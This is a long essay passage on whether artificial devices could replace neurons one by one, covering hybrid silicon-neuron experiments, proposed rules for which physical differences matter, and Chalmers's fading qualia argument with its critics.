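Béhuret, Deleuze and colleagues (2013), in *Cortically-Controlled Population Stochastic Facilitation as a Plausible Substrate for Guiding Sensory Transfer*, extended the approach to a pathway from the eye through the thalamus to the cortex. They imitated the barrage of signals that thalamic cells receive from the cortex by injecting a random mixture of excitatory and inhibitory conductances, which reproduces the overall electrical effect of many cortical cells without a separate substitute for each.

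### Fitting a chip to a particular cell

The lobster circuit captured a cell's general pattern of bursting. In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues tried to copy the responses of individual rat neurons of two types, one from the hippocampus and one from a brainstem region that controls breathing.

They designed analog silicon circuits that imitate ion channels and derived the equations those circuits obey, so any values fitted to a neuron could be transferred directly to the chip. They put an electrode into a neuron in a brain slice, used drugs to block signals from other cells, and injected a current that mixed sudden steps with irregular oscillations. A computer adjusted the values in the equations to minimise the squared difference between the model's voltage and the neuron's, using 940 milliseconds of recording for the hippocampal neuron and 920 for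 the respiratory one.

Abu-Hassan and colleagues then tested the fitted models on currents not used to fit them. Each neuron received 60 different ten-second sequences of current. They report agreement of 94% to 97% between the predicted and recorded voltages, where agreement is 100% minus the typical error as a percentage of the full voltage range. That range is 145 millivolts, so 94% agreement means a typical error of nearly 9 millivolts.

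Spike timing matched much less well. The paper also gives a coincidence score, where 100% means that every spike matches and zero means the match is no better than chance. In the examples shown, the score was 29% and 43% for the hippocampal neuron and 56% and 71% for the respiratory one. As with the networks trained on simulated neurons, a high overall score can hide many spike errors. Some of the mismatch may come from the neuron itself, since random fluctuations can shift its spikes even when the input is the same. But the cells next to a substitute would respond mainly to its spikes, so the coincidence scores matter more for replacement.

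These predictions came from solving the chip's equations in software. The researchers separately tested an actual chip with a simpler design, which had only sodium, potassium and leak channels. Its voltage closely matched what its equations predicted. They did not connect the chip to living tissue.

The model also treated the cell as a single compartment and received current only at the cell body. In a living brain, most signals arrive on the dendrites, and Abu-Hassan and colleagues say the model would need a second compartment to capture the dendrites' active properties. The chip version of the respiratory neuron used 139 billionths of a watt when firing 240 times a second, which is low for electronics but about 700 times a neuron's average share of the brain's power.

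### Devices that handle transmitters and ions

A few devices exchange chemicals with cells. In 2015, Daniel Simon and colleagues in Sweden described an organic electronic "neuron" with a sensor that used enzymes to detect glutamate or acetylcholine. When the concentration rose far enough, the sensor's signal switched on a conducting-polymer pump, which released acetylcholine onto living cells. The cells' internal calcium then rose, showing that the acetylcholine had activated their receptors. The device turned a chemical signal into an electrical one and back, as a neuron does, but it didn't copy the responses of any particular neuron.

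Ting Wang and colleagues reported a similar loop for dopamine in 2022. A carbon electrode detected dopamine, a memristor (a component whose resistance depends on its past activity) processed the signal, and a gel then released stored dopamine when heated. The device could detect dopamine from rat adrenal tumour cells and could activate the same cells by releasing its own. This is closer to a synapse than any electrode, but heating a gel is far slower than the release of transmitter at a real terminal, which takes less than a millisecond.

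Organic electrochemical neurons use polymers that conduct both electrons and ions. Ions from the surrounding fluid enter the polymer and change how well it conducts, so the fluid's composition can alter the device's firing. In 2022, Harikesh and colleagues at Linköping University used one to make a Venus flytrap close. The next year, they described a version that could fire nearly 100 times a second and used it to stimulate a nerve in living mice. Unlike a neuron, these devices don't take in sodium and release potassium during each spike.

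### Matching the voltage of a spike

Most electronic neurons run at higher voltages than cells do, so an amplifier has to convert the signals between them. Abu-Hassan and colleagues' chip design, for example, scales a neuron's 145-millivolt range up to 1.8 volts. In 2025, Jun Yao's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported an artificial neuron that worked at about 0.1 volts, close to the size of a real spike. It used a memristor made with protein nanowires from bacteria. The researchers connected it to living cells and used it to interpret their electrical signals, but a neuron also has to send signals to other cells.

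In April 2026, engineers at Northwestern University tested whether artificial neurons could send signals to living ones. Northwestern's *Printed Neurons Communicate With Living Brain Cells* describes how they printed flexible devices with electronic inks and used them to trigger responses in slices of mouse brain. The devices could produce single spikes, spaced series of spikes and sudden bursts. Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells* reports that the living cells fired at the same pace as the device.

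Live in the Future's *Printed neuron stimulates real brain cells* identifies the living cells as Purkinje neurons and says that the devices survived more than a million cycles. At a Purkinje neuron's usual rate, which the article gives as 50 to 150 spikes a second, a million spikes take between two and six hours. The test showed only that living cells can follow an artificial signal. A substitute for one of those cells would also have to respond to its inputs, which number about 200,000 according to the article.

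### How much of a neuron these devices replace

The lobster and thalamus experiments support a limited version of the first step in the replacement argument. In a small circuit, a device with very different internals can take over one neuron's electrical role well enough to restore a rhythm or complete a feedback loop. The lobster experiments are especially relevant because the researchers removed living cells and the circuit recovered without them.

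No one has yet replaced a neuron across its whole boundary. The hybrid circuits leave out transmitters and ion exchange, while the chemical devices handle one or two transmitters and don't reproduce a specific neuron's spikes. Neither kind of device had to fit into the space of one cell, since the computers, amplifiers and power supplies could sit outside the tissue. Most of the tests used slices or isolated ganglia, which usually survive for hours or days, so they provide little evidence about the slow exchanges that keep synapses and cells alive over months.

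None of the experiments provides evidence about whether replacing neurons changes experience. The researchers measured voltages, rhythms, chemical responses and movements, mostly in tissue removed from the animal. A lobster's stomach rhythm can return to normal whether or not the ganglion ever contributed to anything the lobster felt.

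## Which physical differences may be ignored

No substitute can match a neuron exactly, because only the same object has all the same effects. Calling a device "functionally equivalent" to a neuron therefore means nothing until a rule, called a cutoff, specifies which differences count. Without a cutoff, a critic can reject any substitute over a stray ion, and a defender can dismiss any mismatch as unimportant.

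To compare cutoffs, suppose a substitute matches its neuron in every respect except that it fires one millisecond late and weighs twice as much. A neuron of 5,000 cubic micrometres weighs about 5 nanograms. Doubling that adds about 50 piconewtons of gravitational force, which a few of the neuron's many adhesion bonds could hold. Most people would ignore the extra weight and worry about the delay, since a spike lasts about a millisecond. A useful cutoff should let us explain this judgment and decide whether the delay is acceptable.

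Which physical differences can be ignored may depend on the purpose of the cutoff. A difference that no cell responds to would not disturb the rest of the brain, but it could conceivably still affect the person's experience.

### Behaviour

Chalmers's choice of grain lets us ignore any difference that doesn't change what a person does or would do in any situation. An advantage of this criterion is that behaviour is observable. It also covers situations that never arise, so a substitute that would go wrong only under anaesthesia fails it even if its owner never has surgery.

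The extra weight of one heavier replacement neuron can be ignored. But if all 10^11 neurons doubled in weight, the person's head would be half a kilogram heavier, and her neck muscles would have to work harder to hold it up.

Whether a substitute's delay may be ignored depends on which other cells the surgeon has already replaced. Sound from one side reaches the far ear up to about 0.7 milliseconds late, and cells in the brainstem use this difference to locate the source. One late cell among thousands would make no noticeable difference. But suppose the surgeon has replaced the pathway from the left ear and hasn't started on the right. Every signal from the left now arrives at least a millisecond late, so a voice straight ahead seems to come from the right. Once the right pathway has the same delay, the error disappears. The person could therefore behave normally at the beginning and end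 of the replacement but not in the middle.

The main difficulty with the behavioural cutoff is that behaviour can also be described more or less finely, so we still have to decide which differences count. Godfrey-Smith points out that you may lift your arm a millimetre higher than last time, and asks whether that is the same action. He raises the same problem for a passage in Chalmers's later book *Reality+*, which says that a simulation of a brain will include any process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. An extra millisecond is a difference, though a tiny one. Almost any change to a neuron will alter some of a person's dispositions if these include the exact timing of her movements, but many changes will alter none of them if they include only such things as which words she would say.

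### Noise

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers proposed a cutoff that depends on the neuron's variability. As Godfrey-Smith explains the argument, random processes affect everything a biological system does, so the result of any operation can vary within a range. A substitute only has to stay within that range, because the original could have given the same result if its noise had been different. Chalmers concluded that, for our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing".

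This rule is attractive because physiologists can measure how much a cell varies, and because it gives the makers of a lookup table a reason to think their rounding is harmless. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) compares the problem to digital music. Converting an analogue recording to digital form loses something, but an analogue system already varies from one run to the next, and the rounding error only has to be smaller than that variation. For example, if a cell's voltage fluctuates randomly by about half a millivolt, rounding it to the nearest tenth of a millivolt adds a typical error of 0.03 millivolts, which increases the total fluctuation by less than 0.2%.

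The rule has to apply to a neuron's effects on its surroundings, rather than to all its physical properties. A neuron's weight doesn't randomly double, so if the rule covered every property, a substitute that weighed twice as much would fail because of a difference that no other cell responds to. The extra pull of 50 piconewtons is small compared with the forces on brain tissue whenever the head moves, so the doubled weight may be ignored.

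Keeping each spike within the neuron's normal range of variation isn't enough. Suppose the neuron's spikes naturally vary in timing by about 2 milliseconds either way, and the substitute produces every spike 1 millisecond late. No single late spike would be unusual, but random variation averages out over many spikes and a constant delay doesn't. Over 100 spikes, which takes 20 seconds at five spikes a second, the original's average timing would be uncertain by only 0.2 milliseconds, while the substitute's would be off by 1 millisecond. A synapse that gradually strengthens or weakens according to the order of spikes could respond to such a shift. So the substitute has to match the probabilities of the neuron's outputs, including the average, and not just produce outputs that the neuron might have produced.

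Godfrey-Smith replies to Chalmers that neurons change through normal operation and don't respond the same way twice to the same stimulus. Comparing one operation of the neuron with one of its substitute therefore misses the most important effect, which is that small deviations alter later behaviour and compound over time.

How much a substitute's small errors accumulate depends on whether they are random or all go in the same direction. Suppose each spike changes the strength of a synapse, and the substitute gets each change wrong by a ten-thousandth of the synapse's original strength. After a million spikes, or a little over two days at five spikes a second, random errors would typically add up to 10% of the original strength, while errors in the same direction would add up to 100 times the original strength. Real neurons have mechanisms that pull their activity back towards a usual level,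 and a substitute would need these too, but they correct small random errors much better than a large constant one.

A living neuron's own noise also compounds, so if we could run the same cell twice from the same starting point, its synapses would end up somewhat different. Godfrey-Smith is right that a substitute must reproduce the way the cell changes with use. If it does, and its errors aren't biased, its history after a year is one the original might have had. We can therefore keep the noise cutoff despite his objection if we apply it to whole histories rather than single operations.

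Showing that the substitute's outputs are typical of the neuron doesn't settle what happens to experience. Chalmers's remark was about cognitive capacities, and a critic who thinks experience depends on the material itself can accept this about the outputs.

### Separation of scales

Physicists can often predict large-scale behaviour without following small-scale details. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's study of what copying a brain into a computer would require, attributes this to scale separation. When processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or duration, the larger ones can become independent of most details of the smaller ones. For example, one can predict how a laser's light builds up and dies away without tracking each atom, or the result of a computer's calculation without tracking the currents. Turbulence is the standard counterexample,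 because small eddies affect large ones.

Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as an open question whether the brain has a suitable separation. Most participants at a workshop they held on the subject thought the right level of detail lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry of the cell's metabolism, but that range is wide and the poll was informal.

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think the brain has no such separation. *Biological computation* (Milinkovic, 2026) describes spikes and transmitter release as discrete events within continuously changing voltages, chemical gradients and ion flows. The events and gradients change each other. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, Milinkovic and Aru also argue that working across scales in this way saves the brain energy and is essential to its kind of computation.

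In *Action potentials initiated by single channels opening in a small neuron* (1989), Joseph Lynch and Peter Barry found that one ion channel could trigger a spike in a rat's smell receptor cell, because the cell's electrical resistance is very high. If 2 picoamperes flow through one channel into a cell with a resistance of 5 billion ohms, the voltage changes by 10 millivolts. In a large cortical neuron with a resistance of 50 million ohms, the same current changes it by only a tenth of a millivolt. The effect of a single protein therefore differs so much between these neurons that no one level of detail is right for both.

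People disagree about why the brain lacks tidy layers and what that implies. SelfAwarePatterns says that technology has layers because engineers have to understand and maintain what they build, while evolution doesn't have to understand anything. EuanMcLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, largely agrees about the history. He compares natural selection to a hasty programmer who adds a feature by inserting lines all over the existing code. He also says that brains never have to run each other's software, so they gain nothing from keeping the program separate from the hardware, and doing so uses energy.

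These arguments make it unlikely that a brain divides neatly into software and hardware, but they don't show that every molecular detail affects other cells. Even when a hasty programmer has written messy code, another programmer can replace one function if she knows everything it reads and changes. For a neuron, the equivalent list describes its boundary behaviour, and it may be long. If a single channel opening at random can cause a spike, the substitute can produce spikes at random with the same probabilities, without containing a channel.

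Scale separation means we can ignore the substitute's extra weight, because the forces involved are too small to affect the cells around it. A millisecond's delay still matters, because the brain's signalling depends on spikes, transmitter release and the opening of channels, which all happen over roughly a millisecond.

### Levels that predict themselves

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give a mathematical test for whether lower-level details can be left out. Let X be a full description of a system over time and Z a coarser description calculated from it. Z is informationally closed if

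I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for any stretch of the future. Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that someone who knows the coarse history can predict the coarse future as well as someone who knows every detail.

Rosas and colleagues call Z causally closed if the coarse history captures every difference in the detailed past that changes the probabilities of the coarse future. They prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent, although causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if X leaves nothing relevant out. Software is the model for this idea. *Emergence* (2025) says that changing a program's code reliably controls the computer, whatever the individual electrons are doing.

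One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. Suppose there are four molecules, and at each step one of them, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber. X records where each molecule is, and Z records only how many are on the left. If three are on the left, the number falls to two with probability 3/4 and rises to four with probability 1/4. These probabilities are the same whichever three molecules are on the left, so the count is closed.

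Suppose one molecule is sluggish and moves only half the time when picked. If one molecule is on the left, the probability that the count falls to zero is 1/4 if that molecule is ordinary and 1/8 if it is the sluggish one, so the count is no longer closed. We still don't have to track all four molecules, because the count and the sluggish molecule's position are together enough to predict both.

Closure is the most exact of the proposed cutoffs, and it can guide the design of a substitute. A designer would start with a description of the neuron's boundary behaviour, find which internal details improve predictions of it, and add those to the substitute's internal state. This resembles the rule for merging histories in the toy neuron's table, but applies to a system with random behaviour.

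Under the test, we can ignore the extra weight as long as knowing it doesn't improve predictions of what neighbouring cells do. Whether we can ignore the delay depends on how finely Z records time. If Z counts spikes in intervals of 10 milliseconds, a one-millisecond delay moves about one spike in ten into the next interval. But the order of spikes within an interval can change a synapse, which changes the later counts. Such a coarse description probably isn't closed, so we can't use it to dismiss the delay.

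A harder problem is that closure doesn't determine which description to start with. A system usually has many closed descriptions, and some are useless. If Z is a constant, for example, it predicts itself perfectly. Rosas and colleagues sort closed levels by the computations they carry out, but this gives a hierarchy of levels rather than a single correct one. We still need a way to decide which level matters for behaviour or experience. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, has its own rule for choosing a grain, which is meant to settle this.

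Real systems also fall short of perfect closure. Rafael Harth, a commenter on EuanMcLean's post, pointed out that every electron exerts some force on others, so no coarse description can be perfectly closed. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, said that even his laptop failed the test, because it was affected by a wiring fault that no abstract model would include. EuanMcLean accepted that closure comes in degrees, and argued that brains have less of it than people expect. But then we need to know how much closure is enough, which the cutoff was supposed to settle. The noise rule offers a reasonable standard, which is that the ignored details should change the probabilities too little for anything nearby to respond.

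Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, says that designers guarantee closure in conventional computers but that evolution may have left it partly or wholly absent in brains. Seth, who was also one of Rosas's co-authors, suggests using measures of closure to find out how far neural activity is independent of finer details. These measurements would be a better guide than general arguments about evolution, and the results may well differ between types of neuron.

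### Fever, caffeine and lesions

Consciousness survives a good deal of physical disturbance. People remain conscious after losing large regions of the brain. Alcohol and caffeine alter neurons throughout the brain, and a fever changes the speed of reactions in every cell. In the comments on *Against functionalism*, a dialogue on LessWrong, one participant argued from this that small details inside neurons can't determine whether someone is conscious. If they did, the participant said, minor disturbances should erase consciousness.

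Fever changes the timing of neurons, as the late substitute does. Many biological reactions speed up by a factor of two or three when the temperature rises by 10 degrees. A fever of 40 degrees, three above normal, would therefore speed them up by roughly 25% to 40%, and a process that usually takes 4 milliseconds would take about 3. People with such fevers are often conscious, so a shift of about a millisecond in cells throughout the brain doesn't by itself end consciousness. Adding half a kilogram to the weight of the head presumably wouldn't end it either.

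Surviving a change shows only that the system tolerates it. An aircraft may still fly after one engine fails, but that doesn't make engines irrelevant to flight. Fever and caffeine alter a neuron's chemistry within a limited range, and a lesion leaves the remaining neurons biological. None of them replaces the chemistry with something else. A higher fever can cause delirium or seizures, so the tolerance has limits.

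Small chemical changes can abolish consciousness. A low concentration of an anaesthetic, acting on particular proteins, can do so within a minute. The brain is therefore robust only against some disturbances, and a defender can't assume that an untested one is harmless. This doesn't prove that the proteins matter in their own right, since anaesthetics also disrupt large-scale communication between neurons.

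The same participant argued that octopuses, birds and perhaps bumblebees are conscious even though their nervous systems are very different from ours. These animals suggest that the arrangement of neurons can vary widely. They are weaker evidence that the material of neurons can vary, because they all use living cells, ion channels and transmitters.

Even if the robustness argument succeeds, it shows only that some experience would remain. The participant conceded that disturbances change the content of experience, whereas under Chalmers's principle the experience would be exactly the same. In a comment on EuanMcLean's post, the researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an intermediate standard. Suppose a building manager sets the heating to 20.1 degrees rather than 20. The change in a tenant's brain temperature alters the release of a few packets of neurotransmitter, and he eventually has different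 thoughts and perhaps makes a different decision. Byrnes says the tenant still has his own consciousness and the same kind of experience. On this standard, a substitute doesn't have to preserve a particular train of thought, since a slight change in temperature could also have altered it.

### The case against a sharp cutoff

Godfrey-Smith treats functional similarity as a matter of degree, so he doesn't think a precise line separates the differences that may be ignored from those that may not. He expects small differences to build up as the surgeon replaces more cells. Because a person would change over the months of an operation anyway, he judges whether the replacements leave her unchanged by comparing her life with them to the life she would have had without them. He expects the two to differ in timing and in many other details, so he sees no reason to assume that her experience is unaffected.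 It might change a little at first and much more later.

Timing is especially important in his view of consciousness because he suspects that experience depends partly on large-scale rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. In one experiment he describes, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects of different sizes that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger one. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more interesting, its flicker became synchronised with a 20 to 30 cycle-a-second rhythm in the fly's brain.

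Substitutes that fired late could change such a rhythm. If two of them lengthened a signal's trip around a loop from 40 milliseconds to 42, the rhythm would slow from 25 cycles a second to about 24, which is measurable but still within the normal range. Ned Block has also raised an objection to Godfrey-Smith which suggests that experience tolerates some disturbance. The constant flicker of modern lighting might be expected to disturb the brain's rhythms, but it has no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question.

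If similarity comes in degrees, nobody can claim that the substitute does exactly what the neuron did. But a defender of substrate independence can still claim that a very similar brain has very similar experiences, which is a strong form of the view. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that his argument doesn't show that biological details matter or that a computer couldn't reproduce everything of much importance. The weaker claim fails only if the small differences add up to a large one, which depends on whether they are biased and whether anything corrects them.

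In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that neurons have so many interconnected roles that little besides biological material could fill them all. She leaves aside whether the same organisation would guarantee the same experience.

One of Cao's examples is ATP. According to the passage that EuanMcLean quotes from her paper, ATP carries signals between astrocytes as well as energy. Outside cells, it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spikes and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Inside neurons, it is a source of another molecule that affects transmitter release and the response to later signals, sometimes within a second. A similar molecule won't necessarily work as a substitute, since Cao notes that neurons also have receptors sensitive to guanosine, a close relative of adenosine, but that these produce partly different effects.

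This is a good argument against a substitute that handles only spikes, but it is less persuasive against one that also stores ATP and releases it when the neuron would have. Many of the roles on Cao's list are effects on other cells or responses to them, and the internal roles need an equivalent only if they affect what eventually crosses the membrane. Cao cites the philosopher William Wimsatt's warning against assuming that only what crosses a system's boundary counts. That warning is fair when explaining how a neuron works, but it is weaker if the aim is to leave the neighbouring cells undisturbed, for the reason Mazer gave.

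Even Cao ignores some physical differences. She says the brain's greyish-pink colour isn't one of its functional properties, though she doubts any set of green materials could do everything the brain does. Presumably she would also say that the substitute's doubled weight doesn't matter in itself, but that a material twice as dense might fail at something that does. The delay counts against the substitute directly, because she thinks speed is part of what defines many mental states. How much delay is acceptable would depend on the role in question.

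Seth goes further and defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He points out that a living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains its own boundary, whereas a car factory does not make itself. He argues that because neurons do this, what they do may be inseparable from what they are. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some spikes protect the neuron that fires them by preventing a build-up of harmful chemicals. If so, a neuron's signals would depend partly on its metabolism.

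A substitute wouldn't need that protection, but it would still have to produce the protective spikes because neighbouring cells would receive them. It might need oxygen and glucose sensors to time them. The sensor readings would be additional inputs to the table, but the device wouldn't need to be alive.

Seth's stronger claim is that life itself is what matters for experience. On this view, late signals and extra weight wouldn't rule out a substitute that rebuilt its own parts, but a chip with exactly the right timing and weight might contribute nothing to experience. Seth doesn't claim to have proved this, and he presents his objections to neural replacement only as reasons to doubt that silicon could do a neuron's job.

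### One extra spike

Experiments show that a small difference in one neuron can spread to others. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (2010), Michael London and colleagues recorded from the part of a rat's cortex that receives signals from its whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 extra spikes in the cells it connects to. If a neuron connects to around 1,500 cells, fewer than 2% of them fire an extra spike. They also detected that nearby cells fired more after a single spike.

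If each of the 28 spikes had the same effect, there would be 784 more at the next stage. Activity doesn't grow without limit, because some of the extra spikes are in inhibitory cells, which prevent spikes elsewhere. But before long, many neurons are firing at different times than they otherwise would have.

One neuron can also influence behaviour. In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex* (2008), Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to respond when they felt weak electrical stimulation of the whisker area, then made a single neuron fire a short series of spikes. The rats responded more often than they did without stimulation, and on average the single cell produced a response in about 5% of trials. Brecht and colleagues (2004) had earlier made a rat's whiskers move by stimulating one cell in the motor cortex. Cheng-yu Li, Mu-ming Poo and Yang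 Dan (2009) found that in anaesthetised rats, rapid firing in one cortical neuron could switch the cortex between patterns of activity that resemble two stages of sleep.

These experiments used a series of spikes, a much larger disturbance than one late spike, and Houweling and Brecht's rats had been trained to detect artificial stimulation. Still, the experiments show that a single neuron can matter.

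The evidence seems to favour critics of replacement. If one spike changes what thousands of other cells do, a substitute that fires a millisecond late will soon make the rest of the brain behave differently from how it would have with the original neuron. No realistic device could prevent this, because it would have to match the neuron perfectly.

The original neuron couldn't prevent stray spikes either, because living cells are partly random. If every neuron in the brain fired just one stray spike an hour, the total would be about 28 million every second. London and colleagues calculated that small disturbances, once amplified, make a neuron's voltage vary by roughly 2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that this variation carries no information. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often cells fire rather than on the exact time of each spike. A brain that needed every spike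 to be precisely timed wouldn't work, even with all its original neurons.

Sensitivity to single spikes therefore makes an exact match both impossible and unnecessary. This favours the noise cutoff, provided the substitute matches the neuron's probabilities. London and colleagues' conclusion also makes a one-millisecond delay easier to accept in much of the cortex, though not in the brainstem cells that compare signals from the two ears.

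The same evidence implies a limit on how many imperfect substitutes a brain could tolerate. One cell that fired two false spikes a second would add almost nothing to the existing noise. If all 10^11 neurons did so, and the average neuron fired five real spikes a second, there would be two false spikes for every five real ones. An error that is acceptable when one neuron is replaced might be disastrous when all of them are, so the error allowed in each substitute has to shrink as the number of replacements grows.

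### The critic needs a cutoff too

A living neuron changes physically over time. *Local and global influences on protein turnover in neurons and glia* (Dörrbaum et al., 2018) measured how quickly cells from a rat's brain replace their proteins. Half-lives ranged from less than a day to more than 20 days, and many proteins had half-lives of several days. If a protein has a half-life of five days, fewer than one in a thousand of the original molecules remain after 50 days. A neuron can live for decades, so it replaces most of its proteins many times.

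A critic who says that any physical difference might change a person's mind must explain why the replacement of a neuron's molecules doesn't. The natural answer is that the new molecules are of the same kind as the old ones and do the same work. But a critic who gives that answer has already accepted a cutoff, because it lets us ignore which particular molecules a neuron contains and exactly where they are, as long as certain patterns continue. The critic and the defender then disagree about which patterns matter, and the critic can no longer object merely that the substitute is physically different.

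Neurons don't keep the same number of each part. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit behind the lobster's pyloric rhythm. Versions with very different channels and synapses produced almost the same rhythm. Neural circuits seem to have evolved to work within certain tolerances, and a surgeon could use these as a guide to how closely a substitute must match.

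Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares a living system to a tornado that keeps its spiral shape while the air inside it changes. Chirimuuta accepts that living cells may be crucial to what a nervous system does, but she thinks the patterns that matter will be hard to see in the finest details of individual cells, because those details never stop changing. Cao admires the comparison but is less confident that descriptions at a middle level, above those details, would apply to systems made of different materials.

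Seth can instead answer that the cell's continual rebuilding of itself is part of what makes experience possible, so the turnover of molecules isn't just a disturbance that the mind happens to survive. A chip that never rebuilt itself would then lack something that a neuron keeps even after all its molecules have changed. This position is consistent and gives a principled reason to treat ordinary turnover differently from replacement with silicon. But it needs evidence that self-rebuilding matters to experience in its own right, and not only because it keeps the cell working.

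## From one neuron to the whole brain: does experience change?

If the first three steps of the replacement argument hold, surgeons can replace every neuron without disturbing the rest of the brain and without small differences adding up. The remaining step, step 4, is the claim that the person's experience doesn't change along the way.

### The moving boundary

In Chalmers's series, neighbouring chips exchange signals over an ordinary digital link, so a chip needs chemical equipment only where it meets living cells. The order in which the surgeon replaces the neurons affects how much equipment this saves.

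Even if neurons are replaced one solid block at a time, a chip in the middle of the block may still have living targets on the other side of the brain, because real neurons signal to distant cells as well as nearby ones. If cells signalled only to the cells next to them, only the chips on the block's surface would have living targets, and replacing neurons in blocks would save a lot of physical work. The surface holds 488 of the 1,000 chips in a cube with 10 on each side, but fewer than 6% of the million chips in a cube with 100 on each side.

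If neurons are replaced in random order, nearly every chip would need to release real transmitter until almost the end of the operation, because at least one of its targets would still be biological. Suppose each neuron signals to 1,000 others. When 99% of the brain's neurons are chips, the chance that all 1,000 of a chip's targets are also chips is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Even at 99.9%, the chance is only 37%.

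The digital links also have to carry more than spikes. Neighbouring living neurons affect each other through the electric field, potassium in the fluid between them, and messengers such as nitric oxide. If these influences affect when the cells fire, they are part of the brain's functional organisation, because they make one component's state depend on another's, and leaving them out would change that organisation.

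Keeping the fluid, electrodes and pores between the chips would leave the interior with the chemistry that Chalmers wants to remove. Alternatively, each chip could send its neighbours numbers for the current and potassium its neuron would have released, and the neighbours could calculate the effects. At roughly 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, about 1,000 other cells lie within 200 micrometres of a given neuron. For a neuron with 1,000 synapses, adding a field contribution from each of those cells would roughly double the number of inputs.

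If the engineers choose calculation, the finished brain contains no transmitter and nothing like the original electric field. Organisational invariance implies that this would not change experience. But some theories identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, including the one Hunt and MacIver favour, and on these theories experience would disappear with the field, however accurately the chips calculated its effects.

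### Fading qualia

Chalmers defends step 4 by supposing that it is false and showing that this has implausible consequences. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon system with your functional organisation, which Chalmers calls Robot, has no experience.
2. A series of systems leads from you to Robot. Each has one more chip than the last, and all have the same organisation.
3. You have vivid experiences and Robot has none, so somewhere in the series experience either stops suddenly or fades gradually.
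4. It is very unlikely that experience stops suddenly.
5. It is very unlikely that experience fades gradually.
6. Robot therefore probably does have experience, and nothing fades or stops during the replacement.

Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument rather than a proof. An opponent can still reject the conclusion, but then has to accept that experience either disappears suddenly or fades gradually.

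If experience stopped suddenly, replacing one neuron would take you from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing, and putting the neuron back would restore the experience. Chalmers says that any stopping point, such as 50% or 25% of the neurons, would be arbitrary. A surgeon could also replace the decisive neuron bit by bit, and then a few molecules would make the difference between vivid experience and none. No known fundamental law contains a jump like this.

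Small causes do sometimes have large effects, though. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses an attempt by Sebastián and Martínez to defend sudden loss on these grounds. They imagine that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. If L is just above −1/4, vividness can hold steady at about 0.71. Below −1/4, the only steady value is zero, so the loss of one more neuron makes experience collapse. Mogensen replies that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness follows such an equation. Even if it does, H passes through every value between 0.71 and zero on the way down, and the equation alone doesn't tell us whether this takes a moment or a month. During that time, the person's experience would be fading.

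Chalmers argues against fading by describing Joe, who is about halfway between you and Robot. At the basketball game, Joe sees faded pink where you would see bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd, and feels a slight twinge instead of a throbbing headache. But because he has your organisation, he says exactly what you would say. He admires the bright uniforms, distinguishes shades of red that look the same to him, and may complain about the noise. He is wrong about everything he experiences, though he is attentive and reasons as well as you do. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, and they don't usually claim to be wide awake.

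Chalmers thinks a rational, conscious being is very unlikely to be so wrong about its own experience. Searle's patient is meant to avoid this problem, because he knows he is going blind but can't say so. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to this new belief. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when he believed he could see, and Searle presumably wouldn't say the chips hold the belief.

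Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. He also rejects the comparison with the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand always leaves a heap, so even a single grain must be a heap, because his argument doesn't assume that one neuron never matters. He allows that experience could change gradually, but finds the intermediate cases implausible because people like Joe would be so badly mistaken about their own experience.

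Nick Bostrom has suggested that Joe's experience has the same quality as yours but that there is less of it, in the way that there is less pain when fewer people are suffering. Mogensen points out that this doesn't settle what happens at the end of the series. Robot has experience if the quality never changes, but if the quality stays the same until the last replacement and then disappears, the loss is sudden.

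### Is Joe healthy?

Chalmers's answer about blindness denial depends on nothing being wrong with Joe. Mogensen reports that Ned Block disputed this in a 2023 book. The processes Joe uses to examine his own experience give completely wrong results, so Block thinks it is natural to say they are malfunctioning. Chalmers says they work as well as yours because they have the same functional organisation. Block replies that this begs the question, because the argument is supposed to settle whether functional organisation is all that matters.

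Suppose a mechanic replaces a car's fuel tank with an empty box that sends the gauge the signal a full tank would send. The gauge reads full and nothing inside it is broken, but it no longer shows how much fuel the car has. Likewise, if "healthy" means that the mechanism runs as usual, Joe is healthy, but we can't assume that his judgments about his experience are correct. If it means that those judgments track his experience, he isn't healthy, so he is no exception to the rule that healthy people judge their experience accurately.

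Block objects to step 4. His objection is strongest when the chips are perfect substitutes, because imperfect ones might send signals that let Joe discover his mistake.

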